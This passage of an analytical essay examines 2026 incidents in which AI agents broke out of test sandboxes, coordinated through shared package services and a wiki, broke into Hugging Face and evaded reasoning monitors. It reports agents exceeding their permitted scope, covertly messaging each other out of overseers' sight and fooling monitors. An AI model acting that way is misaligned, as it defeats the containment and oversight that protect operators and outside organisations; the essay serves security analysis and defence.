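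### Sorting the failures

The failures fall into five kinds (over-broad permission, coordination between sandboxes, unknown software flaws, exposed credentials and wrong configuration), and some cases combine two of them:

| Case | Kind of failure | Ordinary rule that applies |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's first message board | Over-broad permission, then coordination across separate sandboxes | Least privilege |
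| OpenAI's second message board | Coordination through a service that did not separate its users | Covert-channel analysis, which NIST's baselines omit |
| Internet access from OpenAI's sandboxes | Unknown software flaws in a service with its own connection | Blocking of unapproved traffic, if it also covers the service |
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Unknown software flaws, and credentials that users had exposed | Protection of credentials, which covers only part of it |
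| Tests at Irregular | Wrong configuration | Blocking of unapproved traffic |
| Kimi K3 | Wrong configuration, by the tester or in the tool's defaults | Blocking of unapproved traffic |

### Were these ordinary engineering errors?

Existing standards mostly cover what happened in the tests at Irregular. NIST's moderate baseline already requires a system to block all unapproved traffic. In Harvard Gazette's *When AI goes rogue* (2026), a researcher says that security specialists had long seen such threats coming and should have been working harder on stronger sandboxes.

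Much of the OpenAI case fits this view too. Sharing one credential among many users is bad practice whether the users are people or programs. Staff saw a warning in May and another in June but let the work continue. In *Is sandboxing sufficient to contain rogue agents?*, Matthew Green (2026), a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, criticises OpenAI for rebuilding the package service without fixing a flaw in its operating system that had been public for weeks.

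OpenAI says in its defence that it had tested and validated the sandbox, and that the agents got out by combining flaws nobody knew about. No standard can require a company to fix an unknown flaw, but a company can arrange its network so that one flaw is not enough to let agents out. The retailer's sealed sandbox, described at the start, had a copy of the package registry inside the boundary. If OpenAI's service had been a copy like that, with no internet connection of its own, the agents could have taken control of it and still had no way out through it. Somebody would have had to bring in new packages by a separate process, which would have slowed the research. OpenAI acknowledged a similar slowdown in July, when it imposed strict controls "at the cost of research velocity".

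This might not have been enough either. One agent had gained control of the virtual machine around its sandbox before OpenAI's network controls blocked its first attempt to reach the internet. With more time, agents might have found a route through another part of the research network.

### Did growing capability turn a weakness into a breach?

OpenAI concluded that its models have become "powerful, persistent, and collaborative enough" to find and exploit weaknesses across several computer systems. On this view, the package service was an acceptable risk until the agents improved.

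Schneier (2026), in *Using a VM to Contain an AI Agent*, relays the findings of a security tester who asked GPT-5.6-Cyber to break out of a virtual machine. The model succeeded so often that the tester concluded that an off-the-shelf virtual machine cannot contain a modern agent with hacking skills. Anthropic had reported in May that virtual machines worked well in its products, but the agents there were mostly doing office work and programming. The two findings are compatible if the same barrier stops an agent that runs into it by chance but not one that is trying to break out.

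Persistence mattered more than skill in the incidents at Irregular, where Claude used basic techniques such as exploiting weak passwords. Its runs there involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and a model that gave up after 20 minutes might never have found the open connection. In OpenAI's case, agents using the most reasoning effort accounted for most of the activity. Large computing budgets and disabled refusals make a test more informative, but they also make the model more likely to find flaws in the container.

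A calculation suggests how both explanations can be right. Suppose a test environment depends on 100 settings, and staff get each one right 99% of the time. The chance that at least one is wrong is then 63%. If an agent has a 1% chance of finding and using any given mistake, the chance of a breach is only about 1%, and the company may run such tests for years without trouble. If the agent finds and uses every mistake, the chance of a breach rises to 63%. The company's security is no worse than before, and every mistake broke an existing rule.

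The engineering reading is therefore right about what to fix, and the capability reading explains why the fixes became urgent. A company that blames only capability may overlook easy repairs, while one that blames only engineering may repair the known mistakes and resume testing, as OpenAI did on 7 July.

Neither reading explains why the agents used the openings they found. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) observe that AI safety researchers have mostly treated the incidents as a crisis of alignment, and propose a middle ground between these researchers and security specialists. OpenAI's later tests support a position of this kind. When OpenAI gave models the instructions and surrounding software that ChatGPT uses, their tendency to break into infrastructure during ExploitGym fell by a factor of more than 100. But with tens of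 thousands of agents, even a small remaining tendency could lead one of them to write a note that starts a message board.

Covino and colleagues also blame a combination of capability and gaps in alignment and control. They call the attack the first publicly verified case of AI models carrying out an entire break-in at an uninvolved organisation on their own. Their most useful point is that outsiders depend on companies to report such events, a problem that better sandboxes would not solve. The incident probably fell below the reporting thresholds in the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and no federal rule requires reports on models that a company uses only internally. Even if ordinary standards already forbade most of these mistakes, someone outside the company still has to find out about them.

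### Separate sandboxes with something in common

In a passage of his essay that Willison quotes, Green also warns about agents outside the laboratories. He points out that agents in separate sandboxes left instructions for each other in a shared package store, and that the instructions changed what the recipients did. He then imagines people's personal assistants doing the same through e-mail, chat and shared documents. That setup has the ingredients of a worm, a harmful program that spreads from one computer to the next. OpenAI's researchers have shown that models will pass on instructions that copy themselves, although Green knows of no case outside experiments.

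The comparison with personal assistants is imperfect. About 95% of the agents in the Hugging Face attack were copies of one model, they all had tasks from one test, and many shared the same problem. Assistants from different companies, working for different people, have less reason to cooperate. A worm can spread without cooperation, though, if recipients follow instructions they should ignore. Personal assistants also have legitimate access to e-mail and documents, so an attacker would not have to break into anything.

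Closing one shared service does not remove the problem, because agents can communicate through any place that one can write to and another can read. *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (Moody, 2026) describes OpenAI agents that used an old German-language wiki as a message board and imitated an administrator's account name. Moody objects that calling agents "rogue" misleadingly treats software like a person. The objection is fair, but a shared channel is a problem whatever the agents are called.

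The retailer could have this problem with only two agents. Suppose its customer-service agent writes fault reports that its coding agent reads. A customer's message could contain an instruction that the first agent copies into a report and the second follows, even though both sandboxes work perfectly. The retailer could make the first agent fill in a form with an order number and one of ten fault codes. A choice among ten codes carries about 3.3 bits, too little for an instruction useful to an attacker. The coding agent would also lose the customer's description of the fault, so the retailer might let a person pass that on when the code is not enough.

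### What the laboratories changed

OpenAI is moving code from its agents into more isolated sandboxes and has cut back their internet access. It designed the new network controls so that breaking into one service does not by itself open a route to the internet or to other internal systems. It is also using its own models to attack these boundaries continuously. These changes address the main weakness in the old setup, and repeated attacks test the boundaries better than a single validation before the agents arrive.

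The company also requires monitors to read the agents' written reasoning whenever models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools in training or tests. These monitors were not running during the July tests. OpenAI calculates that the current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. That may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved the monitors' ability to recognise this kind of behaviour while it investigated the incident. In June, the on-call staff let the run continue, but for the most serious alerts staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

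Anthropic's experience is a reason not to rely only on monitors that read a model's written reasoning. When it tested new monitors of this type on its own incidents, they missed the one involving Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning led them to classify the environment as a simulation. Separate monitors that can block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. Anthropic has also hardened its test environments and set requirements for outside testers who run unreleased models without the usual safeguards. METR is to investigate Anthropic's incidents for at least eight weeks, compared with six days at OpenAI, and may examine transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

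Both companies are changing how they train models. OpenAI now rewards agents for recognising a broken task and stopping, and is teaching them to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources. Anthropic has added tests that a model can solve only by going outside its permitted scope. Removing impossible tasks would help too, but developers can't always tell which tasks are impossible, and people will give agents impossible tasks in ordinary work.

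OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned training run was still on hold in late August. It says it will slow capability development when its safeguards need time to catch up. Anthropic supports a coordinated slowdown that outsiders could verify. A pause at one company gives it time to repair its own boundaries, but OpenAI expects other developers' models, including open ones, to reach similar capabilities soon.

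Green reports that OpenAI again paused training of its latest internal model in September, after catching an agent using another overlooked route to reach an outside chatbot. The new isolation had evidently not closed every route, but this time OpenAI did not let the training continue.
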